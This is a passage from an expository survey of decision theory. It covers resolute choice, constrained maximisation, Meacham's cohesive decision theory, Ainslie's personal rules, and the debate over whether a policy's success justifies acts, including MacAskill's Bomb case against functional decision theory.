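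A *sophisticated* chooser starts at the end of the tree. She works out that she would order alcohol, concludes that going to the bar is worth 0, and stays at home with 4. If a friend would go with her and make sure nobody served her alcohol, she would accept this help as long as it reduced her payoff by less than 6. If it reduced her payoff by 1, she would end up with 9.

A *resolute* chooser goes to the bar, orders juice because that was her plan, and gets the full 10 without paying anyone. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, holds that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even when it changes none of the later payoffs. In the toxin puzzle, a resolute chooser gets $995,000 and a sophisticated one gets nothing.

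Resolve can fail. If the probability that she keeps to her plan is *r*, going to the bar is worth 10*r*, which is better than staying at home only if *r* is greater than 0.4. Someone who cannot trust herself that much should choose as a sophisticated planner would. McClennen's claim is about what it would be rational to do at the bar, so she can accept it and still doubt that she will do it.

### Constrained maximisation

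David Gauthier used a similar idea to argue that it is rational to keep agreements. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself. A *constrained maximiser* does the same, except that she keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep them too. She does well because others are willing to deal with her.

How well she does depends on how accurately people can read each other. Take the payoffs from Aomame's dilemma: $5 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $10 for a lone defector while the other gets nothing. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and that people meet at random. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that a straightforward maximiser passes for a constrained one and exploits her. In all other meetings, both defect.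 The average payoffs are:

Constrained: ½ × [5*p* + (1 − *p*)] + ½ × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*p* − 0.5*q*

Straightforward: ½ × [10*q* + (1 − *q*)] + ½ × 1 = 1 + 4.5*q*

The constrained disposition is better if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages $2.70 and a straightforward one $1.90. But if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the constrained maximiser averages $2.05 and the straightforward one $2.35, so it is better to be a straightforward maximiser whom others sometimes mistake for a trustworthy person.

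Gauthier's argument, as MacIntosh sets it out in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes two claims. The first is that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because having it yields the highest utility practically attainable in dealings with other people. The second is that once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. Gauthier needs both claims, but even where the calculation above favours the disposition, it supports only the first.

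### Why keep to the plan?

Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man suspects that the robber will kill them all anyway to leave no witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He then begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber may as well flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he did under its influence was irrational.

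A defender of Gauthier may answer that a drugged man no longer deliberates, whereas a constrained maximiser does. Another of Parfit's examples avoids this reply. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by constantly threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and the threats stop. One day the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave knows that the master will carry out the threat, but he refuses and both die. Acquiring the disposition was a good gamble, but it seems absurd to say that he was right to die rather than hand over a coconut.

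Gauthier later restricted his claim, holding that an agent should keep to a plan only if she will do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. This deals with the slave example, because he would have done better as a slave and so should hand over the coconut. In the toxin puzzle, the agent should drink, because $995,000 is better than the nothing she would have had without the plan. The motorist should pay for the same reason. The restriction also separates Gauthier from updateless theorists, since someone who pays Omega after tails is $100 worse off than if she had never had the policy.

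But when the agent picks up the vial that afternoon, she has already adopted the plan, so her only options are to drink and have $995,000 or not drink and have $1,000,000. Gauthier and McClennen reply that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, and that always choosing the best available act does not serve them best. This reply assumes that one should first assess ways of deliberating and then judge acts by them. Someone who assesses acts directly can agree that resolute people are richer and still see no reason to drink.

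Michael Bratman defends a more modest kind of resoluteness. He holds that there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and that an agent should normally avoid changing a plan in ways she will later regret. He applies this to Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings of electric current. Each week the self-torturer may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so one more step always looks worthwhile, but the highest settings are agonising. Bratman thinks the self-torturer should decide in advance where to stop and then stop there, because if he changes the plan whenever he wants to go further, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets.

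Looking ahead to regret has the opposite effect in the toxin puzzle. By the evening, an agent who drank will be ill and will know that she could have kept the money without drinking. An agent who abandoned the plan will have no cause for regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should resist going further, but no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin. Bratman's test accounts for both facts, but an agent who follows it has to give up the million.

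### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), by contrast, think that an agent who is unable to bind herself may suffer such losses without having made any mistake. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She may stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes finitely many, but God expels her if she takes infinitely many.

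In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Satan offers the pieces one after another at ever shorter intervals, finishing after two minutes. Whatever else Eve takes, accepting any one piece gives her a little more apple, and one piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If each choice doesn't affect her other choices, she does better to accept every time. She therefore takes the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

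If Eve can bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more, she gets almost the whole apple and stays in the Garden. The commitment must be completely reliable, because if she still had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational to take every piece if she cannot bind herself and her choices do not influence one another. They reject the idea that a series of rational choices could be irrational as a whole. An agent always faces some particular decision, they argue, so a standard that applied only to the series could not motivate her. In their view, Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her to someone with circular preferences. Both can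 be made poorer by a series of trades that are each attractive, though Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

Meacham generalises this defence into a *Binding Principle*, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Agents who can bind themselves have extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. Greater willpower would not help in the same way. If Eve planned to choose as CDT requires, willpower would only make her carry out that plan, and if she carried out a different plan, she would no longer be following CDT.

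### What else the principle would excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, but Meacham shows that their principle helps EDT in its dispute with CDT. Evidential theorists point out that one-boxers usually end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists can reply that EDT also leaves people poorer in some cases, such as when both boxes are transparent.

Arntzenius gives another such case. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Under CDT she ignores this, backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 over the series. Under EDT she backs the Red Sox every time, because that bet wins more if she has been told she will win and loses less if she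 has been told she will lose. She expects to lose $7 over the series.

An agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictor would commit to betting on the Yankees under EDT as well, and she would commit to one-boxing before seeing the transparent boxes. According to the Binding Principle, neither case then counts against EDT. But binding does not help under CDT if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the forecast before she was born. The principle therefore answers Arntzenius's own example against EDT but not the complaint that two-boxers end up poor.

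The principle also defends theories that fail to recommend themselves. Before the agent sees the transparent boxes, EDT ranks always one-boxing above following EDT. CDT ranks taking the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple and then stopping above following CDT. These conflicts disappear if the agent can bind herself, so they need not mean that something is wrong with either theory.

CDT benefits most from commitment in cases of decision instability. Suppose Death will meet a man in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by predicting where the man will go. Under CDT, the surer the man is of going to one city, the better the other looks. Meacham discusses a version, due to Reed Richter, in which the man stands between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until jackals come to eat him. He sets off towards one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting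 there, turns back, and spends four miserable hours going back and forth in the desert. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would walk straight to one of the cities.

Meacham thinks the principle excuses too much. One could similarly defend CDT by saying that the man could toss a coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him an even chance of survival. But someone with such a coin faces a different and much easier problem. The power to bind oneself also changes the problem, and a theory's good advice in the changed problem does not excuse its bad advice in the original one.

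This defence would be good if no theory could do better without binding. Meacham accepts that a theory is not at fault for failing to do the impossible, so the dispute is about whether some other rule would have saved Eve.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* is such a rule. Under it, an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She evaluates *comprehensive strategies*, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, where a decision problem consists of her beliefs, her utilities and her options at the time. The value of a strategy is:

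CoEU(strategy) = Σ P₀(w : strategy) × U₀(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. U₀ are her initial utilities, and P₀(w : strategy) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. In an evidential version of the theory, supposing this means conditioning on it, while in a causal version it means considering only what following the strategy would bring about. She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to her present problem, which includes what she has since learned.

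Unlike Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, Meacham does not require the agent to have made a plan. The motorist who wakes up at home after an unexpected rescue has no resolution to keep, but she still pays under the evidential version of the theory. Eve may stop taking pieces of the apple even though she never resolved to, but the theory doesn't require her to stop. No strategy is best, since taking one more piece is always slightly better, so Meacham accepts any strategy that comes close enough. For each piece, some acceptable strategy includes taking it, so Eve is always permitted to continue. Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman would oblige her to stop at a million pieces if she had adopted a plan to do so.

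Meacham considers several candidates for the initial beliefs. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give those priority over her later ones. Meacham prefers the agent's *ur-prior*, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. A related proposal uses the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. The agent may not know what her initial beliefs were, so Meacham also offers a version that averages over the possibilities and uses her present utilities.

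Whether P₀ stands for an agent's first beliefs or for an ur-prior can change what she does. Suppose she started life already sure of what was in both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If P₀ stands for those first beliefs, no strategy is evidence about the contents, and the best strategy has her take both boxes. An ur-prior avoids this result by leaving out whatever she knew from the start, but it requires some fact about what a person with no evidence ought to believe. Subjective Bayesians, who allow different people to have different ur-priors, must accept that two people who now have the same evidence may have to act differently because their ur-priors differ.

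Several critics have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, the critics are assuming that cohesive decision theory is false. If it means doing what the correct theory prescribes, and cohesive decision theory is correct, then an agent who follows her initial beliefs is acting reasonably. Meacham thinks the theory should be judged by how intuitive its verdicts are.

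That is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but Meacham admits that some of the verdicts are unattractive. Under the evidential version, the agent should leave $1,000 behind even when the boxes are transparent. The alcoholic should go to the bar, because the theory ranks strategies on the assumption that she will follow them, and going and ordering juice is worth 10. But if she is 90% sure that she will give in, going is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to her, while staying at home is worth 4. If someone doubts her own resolve, acting as she would have bound herself to act can be much worse than allowing for her weakness.

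### Personal rules

*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* observes that standard decision theory seems to imply that people will always give in to temptation, which leaves self-control to be explained. The psychiatrist George Ainslie traces many lapses to the way people discount delayed rewards. As a smaller, earlier reward gets close, its value to them rises so steeply that it exceeds the value of a larger, later one.

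Suppose staying up late is worth 6 to someone that evening, while going to bed early is worth 10 the next day. She discounts each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. The day before, staying up is worth 6/2 = 3 and going to bed early is worth 10/3, about 3.33, so she plans an early night. When the evening comes, staying up is worth 6 and going to bed early only 10/2 = 5, so she stays up.

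Ainslie's remedy is a *personal rule*, such as "early nights on weekdays", under which she treats tonight's choice as a precedent for later ones. If she thinks of tonight as settling several evenings in a row, she compares two whole series of discounted rewards:

| Evenings settled | Always stay up | Always go to bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.50 | 12.83 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 17.18 |

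If the choice covers four or more evenings, going to bed is better even by the values she has while tempted. But tonight she can choose only tonight's bedtime, so she needs some reason to think that her choices on the other evenings will match tonight's.

Tonight's choice may *cause* the later ones, for example by starting a habit. Suppose that she will either go to bed early on all of the next six evenings or stay up on all six, and that going to bed early tonight would raise the probability of six early nights from 0.3 to 0.8. Six early nights are worth about 2.62 more to her now than six late ones. By going to bed early tonight, she therefore gains 0.5 × 2.62 = 1.31 on later evenings and loses 1 tonight, so she goes to bed under both CDT and EDT.

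Tonight's choice may instead predict her later choices without affecting them. Perhaps some people have a steady temperament that makes them go to bed early every night, and her choice tonight is a sign of whether she is one of them. If the probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.3, she still goes to bed early under EDT. Under CDT she stays up, because an early night can't change her temperament and would only leave her worse off by 1. As in the tickle defence, she also stays up under EDT if she already knows her own temperament well.

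Arntzenius and colleagues draw the same distinction for Eve. If her choice about the first piece would cause her to make the same choice about all the others, she should refuse it. They then imagine that a different adviser decides about each piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, but if he thinks they are like him, refusing his piece would make him more confident that they refuse theirs. An evidential theorist would count that as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues do not, so their adviser takes the piece. Someone who follows CDT and sees her later selves as like-minded strangers is in the adviser's position.

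On Ainslie's account, however, a precedent can be a cause as well as a symptom. She will be tempted again tomorrow evening, and will keep her rule only if she expects to keep it on enough evenings after that. Her main evidence for this will be her own record. If she stays up tonight, she will have less confidence in the rule tomorrow, and so less reason to keep it. Her lapse causes the next one by changing what she believes about herself, so she can take this effect into account under CDT.

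This works best when she foresees no last occasion. Suppose the rule covers only the next seven evenings and she foresees all her choices. On the seventh, no later evening depends on the precedent, so she stays up. She knows this on the sixth, so going to bed early then would not change what she does on the seventh, and she stays up then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, including tonight. A rule without an end date, or one whose end she cannot foresee, does not unravel like this.

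Robert Nozick suggested another way to give a single choice more weight. If the self-torturer comes to see one more step as standing for every further step, that step can seem as horrible to him as the highest settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *symbolic utility* and notes that it can influence someone whose next step makes almost no causal difference. Because it changes how much he values the step, he can refuse the step under either CDT or EDT. But if the step neither causes nor predicts any others, its symbolic meaning gives him no information about where he will end up. Symbolic utility can therefore get him to stop, but he still needs some other reason to think this is the right place to stop.

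## Does a policy's success justify an act known to be worse?

People who keep their resolutions, leave the $1,000 behind or refuse to give in to threats often do better than people who take the best available act every time. Defenders of policies use this to argue that the acts themselves are rational. Their argument from success runs as follows:

1. Agents who follow a certain policy end up better off on average than agents who judge each act separately.
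2. We should judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers fare.
3. So a theory that tells agents to follow the policy is better than one that does not.
4. Rational agents do what the better theory tells them to do.
5. So the acts that the policy requires are rational, even when the agent knows that another act would leave her better off.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise by appealing to what parents want. They argue that anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. It would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children.

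### Riches and opportunities

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million, because there was no million to take when they chose. In his view, they are poor because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He calls irrationality "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that taking one box causes the reward.

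To assess the reply, suppose that 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time about each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers who had the same box contents, whether the box was full or empty. One-boxers have the higher average only because nearly all of them had a full box before they chose.

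Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. She eventually concludes that the sign of a rational person is the wealth she creates in the long run, not the wealth she ends up with.

Erica can reasonably answer that comparing the savings of heirs and orphans would be unfair because the heirs' advantage didn't come from how they make decisions, whereas the one-boxers' advantage does. Chloe can accept this and still say that the advantage is in the past, and that nobody can gain it by turning down $1,000 now.

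Lewis himself did not think his reply should convince a one-boxer. He tried to show that everyone, including evidential theorists, must admit that a predictor could reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. But no choice fits the announcement:

- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. One-boxing is then excellent evidence of the million, which makes it rational.
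- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxing becomes excellent evidence of the million, which makes it rational.
- If the two choices are equally good, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, and the choices are not equally good.

Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and a one-boxer can consistently deny that irrational choosers ever get rich, except by surprise. Lewis calls this a standoff.

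His proof assumes that the agent stays convinced, while she deliberates, that the prediction is correct. That assumption fails when she can see the million. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that followers of EDT and CDT both tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent. Evidential theorists who taunt two-boxers for being poor must therefore answer the same taunt from people who choose by policy.

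### Experiments on acts and experiments on theories

Greene defends what he calls "success-first" theories, which are based on the results of adopting them rather than on a particular account of expected utility. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies one thing, controls for whatever does not depend on it, and records what happens.

In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory that people have before the prediction, those whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. Making the boxes transparent changes neither result. In the multivitamin example, both experiments favour saving the money.

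Greene thinks we should study theories. A lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent someone from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. He also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such, because the predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to one-box, whatever her reasons. Greene thinks someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off.

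As a precedent, Greene cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without consulting each other. They would win a prize if their answers matched. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and pairs who answer at random win half the time. People do much better, because most say heads. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

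But saying heads is also the best act for someone who expects her partner to say it. Schelling's example shows that results can reveal a good rule that the axioms missed, but not that an agent should follow a good rule when another act would be better for her.

Greene's experiments also support one-boxing in fewer cases than the argument from success requires. He starts the experiment when an agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. The greater wealth of one-boxers then measures the success of whatever made them one-boxers, and Greene says it no longer tests their rationality.

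A similar difficulty affects the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act before she had any evidence. Suppose the prediction was made at noon on 1 July 2017. Without evidence, she doesn't know whether that moment has passed. Binding herself to one-boxing costs her $1,000 either way and gains her $1,000,000 only if the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, she therefore one-boxes only if her initial probability that it is still to come is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence would have any definite probability for this. He finds none of the existing success-first theories entirely satisfactory.

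### Which problems are fair tests?

Any decision theory does badly if someone punishes its followers. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* mentions a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and a parent there would hope that her daughter had adopted any other theory. So we have to decide which results count before we can judge theories by their results.

Greene sets three conditions for a fair test of ideal decision making. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, since nobody blames a flu treatment for failing to help people who only think they have flu. She must have unlimited time and ability to think. The rewards must not depend on which theory she uses, though they may depend on what she does or would do. If someone poisoned every patient who took the flu treatment, a placebo would give better results, but we would learn nothing about the treatment.

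Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar idea of fairness. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. An evidential theorist will count evidential dependence, and by that measure EDT often does best. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot influence. Schwarz sees no way to choose among these readings without already favouring one of the theories.

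One of his examples meets Greene's conditions and still counts against FDT. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather live miserably than not exist. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 10 and a childless life 50. If FDT recommended having no child, there is a 90% chance that her father would have had none. Under FDT, she calculates:

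Having a child: 10

Having no child: 0.1 × 50 = 5

She therefore has the child and is miserable. Under CDT, she takes her existence for granted, has no child and gets 50. The rewards do not depend on her own theory, and adopting a theory now cannot influence what her father did, so Greene's experiment favours CDT. A defender of FDT could say that people like her are more likely to exist if FDT recommends having children. That is true in the example, but it concerns who comes to exist, and she already exists.

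In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski proposes a more exact definition of fair problems, as those that one can draw as a game tree with a single player. The tree shows every chance event and every choice, what the player knows at each choice, and the payoff at the end of each path. These payoffs cannot depend on her decision theory. A simulation of the player appears in the tree as an earlier choice that she cannot tell apart from her own.

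The updateless choice is then the policy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. This clear standard answers the complaint that nobody has defined what FDT is supposed to be best at. But a causal theorist can draw the same tree and measure success from the point the player has reached.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill devised the Bomb case to show how much this difference can matter. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would choose. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and nothing there if he predicted Left. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She learns from a note that he predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. She has a happy life, she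 is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and Wei Dai points out in a comment on the critique that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, so a real agent who sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor made a mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so even an updateless agent who sees the bomb pays the $100. The case is a problem for updateless theories only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

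Suppose that she did, and let D be the amount in dollars that avoiding death is worth to the agent. Before she looks into the boxes, her two policies for what to do if she sees a bomb have these expected costs:

Taking Right: almost exactly $100

Taking Left: D ÷ 10²⁴

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. Valuing life that highly would be very unusual, since anyone who crosses a road to collect $100 accepts a far greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion. An agent who follows FDT, or any updateless theory, therefore takes Left and burns, while an agent who follows CDT or EDT pays $100 and lives.

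In another comment on the critique, Demski compares her to a gambler who accepts an excellent bet and loses. The odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour, so losing is no reason to call the bet irrational. A different commenter compares her to passengers whose plane crashes, since nobody thinks they were foolish to board.

The agent in Bomb has not yet taken a box, whereas the gambler has already lost her stake and the passengers cannot get off in mid-air, so neither comparison quite fits. The agent is more like a passenger who sees the engine on fire before take-off and can still get off. The defender of Left has to explain why that passenger should stay on board, and the low risk at the time of booking does not explain it.

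### When the agent knows every outcome

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle, because we need expected utility only when we are uncertain. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so she should take Right.

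Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover cases of near certainty. His reply seems right, since taking Left would look no more sensible if the agent gave a tiny probability to the bomb being a dud.

Commenters on the critique object that the principle also rules out acts that seem reasonable, such as paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case. But paying may seem reasonable only because the hitchhiker owes the driver the money.

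Another example from the comments is a bet on a fair coin, offered by a good predictor, with no rescue or debt of gratitude involved. The agent receives $2 if she calls the coin correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but neither side has to pay. If she wins, the predictor will pay only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of not paying is worth nothing. If she loses, she knows that paying will only cost her $1. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she keeps the dollar, so she can't profit from the bet unless she can bind herself to pay.

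The example shows that people who reject the principle can accept some favourable bets that its followers cannot. This is a real disadvantage of the principle, though a causal theorist will attribute it to being unable to make a commitment. The example does not show that paying is rational after the coin has landed.

One commenter suspects that Bomb seems so decisive because people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Suppose a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb and the predictor errs once in 100 cases. Left now costs $10 on average and Right costs $100, so Left is still the better policy. But an agent who sees the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Paying the larger sum is no longer horrifying, but it still looks like a mistake, so the intuition against Left does not come entirely from the fire or the tiny probability.

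### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz raises the same objection with a case closer to ordinary life. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. Under FDT he refuses, because people who refuse are much less likely to face blackmail.

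How reliable the blackmailer has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. If the blackmailer is wrong with probability *e*, the two policies have these expected costs:

Refusing: *e* × $1,000,000

Paying: (1 − *e*) × $1

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong less than about once in a million cases, so that someone who would refuse is very unlikely to be threatened. If the blackmailer is less reliable, the man pays under FDT too, and the theories agree.

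Schwarz objects that the man cannot now choose to be someone who hasn't been blackmailed. He admits that he cannot prove this objection decisive from premises his opponents share. People who would refuse do better on average across a population, but among people facing the threat, those who pay do better. Schwarz thinks that we should compare theories across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and that selfish followers of CDT usually do better by that measure. He doesn't claim he can prove that this is the right measure either.

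He also offers another explanation of why it can be good to be the sort of person who refuses. A man with a strong sense of pride may prefer ruin to giving in. Refusing is then the best act by his own values, and he refuses under CDT. Similarly, suppose that two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. If one of them cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, she compares total years:

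| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is never worse for her and may be much better. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about others. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but people hardly ever face that problem.

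This weakens any argument that FDT is true because refusing threats is useful, since evolution or upbringing could produce the same behaviour by giving people different values. A purely selfish person who has no pride would not benefit in this way. Schwarz accepts that such a person might do better over a lifetime in our world by following FDT, but he does not think this makes FDT's recommendations correct.

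### Two answers to two questions

MacAskill proposes to keep what is attractive about policies without accepting that the agent should take Left. He relies on a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which determines what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which someone uses to choose. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she would play badly if she thought only about that, so she also uses rules such as "don't bring out your queen too early". Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and standing by her friends than by calculating the effects of everything she does.

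MacAskill's *global causal decision theory* applies the causal standard separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we might assess. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even when a cooperative disposition is the right one to have. The disposition is useful to someone who will meet the same people again, or whose character others can recognise before they deal with her. The two judgements are consistent because one is about the act and the other is about the disposition.

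On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly been asking which procedure it would be best to have, while CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right. MacAskill adds that no real person would do best by always following any of these theories, because a human brain could not carry out the calculations and rules of thumb work better.

The view settles much of the dispute, but it still implies a verdict on Bomb, where the agent can take only one box. MacAskill would say that being disposed to take Left might have been useful but that actually taking it would be wrong. He would therefore accept the first premise of the argument from success but reject the step from a successful policy to a rational act.

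Global CDT also does not endorse every policy that is best ex ante. It judges a disposition only by what having it would cause. Someone who first hears of Omega's coin after it has landed tails gains nothing by becoming someone who pays. A follower of FDT would say she should pay anyway.

Demski replies in the comments that it is uncomfortable for CDT to recommend becoming an agent who does not follow it. Given a choice of procedures for later problems, a follower of CDT or EDT would often pick something closer to FDT, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT. In Demski's view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should choose the best acts. Distinguishing between procedures, policies and acts clarifies this demand but does not refute it. However, a theory can recommend that people stop following it without being false. If a demon tortured everyone who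 believed in arithmetic, it would be wise to stop believing in it, but arithmetic would still be true.

### Advising an agent and designing one

Demski has since argued more fully against the idea that evaluating acts and evaluating policies are just separate questions. The argument begins with the difference between advising an agent and designing one. An adviser tells the agent what to do at a single point, given her present beliefs and options. A designer chooses a whole decision procedure and sees how well it does on a problem.

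Demski defines a decision procedure as a function that assigns an act to each combination of beliefs and options. A decision problem is a function from procedures to outcomes, which may involve chance. A predictor can test the procedure at several points in the problem, including imaginary ones, but cannot read its code. MacAskill's description of Bomb therefore covers only one point in a decision problem. A full description would also include how the agent came to face the bomb.

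This requirement can expose faulty problems. In one problem, an imaginary lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and the agent is supposed to believe that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But if she follows CDT and knows that people like her always smoke, she can't use smoking to tell which of them have the lesion. She must either reject the statistics or believe that they don't apply to her. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the agent's beliefs match what happens when an agent using that procedure faces the problem. The lesion problem is not calibrated for CDT, and it would be unfair to judge a theory by how its followers act on beliefs that are false of them.

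Bomb passes this test if the agent knows how the predictor works. We can give the agent any procedure. An agent that takes Left will nearly always find it empty and lose nothing, while one that takes Right will nearly always lose $100. The scene MacAskill describes occurs only once in a trillion trillion runs of the procedure that takes Left, so a designer who cares about average results will choose that procedure.

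Lewis would not have accepted calibration as a general requirement, because he wanted decision theory to guide people who do not fully know themselves. Demski answers that designers do not deliberately build such flaws into an agent, but concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and that learning from evidence does not always correct them. Calibration is a simplification, and a more realistic theory would describe what an agent can be expected to learn.

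The result also depends on what kind of calibration we require. A permissive version allows a predictor to imagine an agent who is certain that she sees a real bomb. A stricter version requires even an imagined agent to assign the right probability to being imaginary. Only the permissive version supports updateless choice in the way Demski wants. Demski prefers it because it seems to cover more problems, but is open to the idea that both cover the same ones.

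An adviser could accept all this and still say that her job is to help the agent who is looking at the bomb. Demski responds that something is a single agent because its many parts and choices serve shared purposes. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps blood for the same body. Good advice should therefore not make one of the agent's choices work against another. In the coin bet, an agent who refuses to pay after losing deprives herself of the $2 she would otherwise have received after winning.

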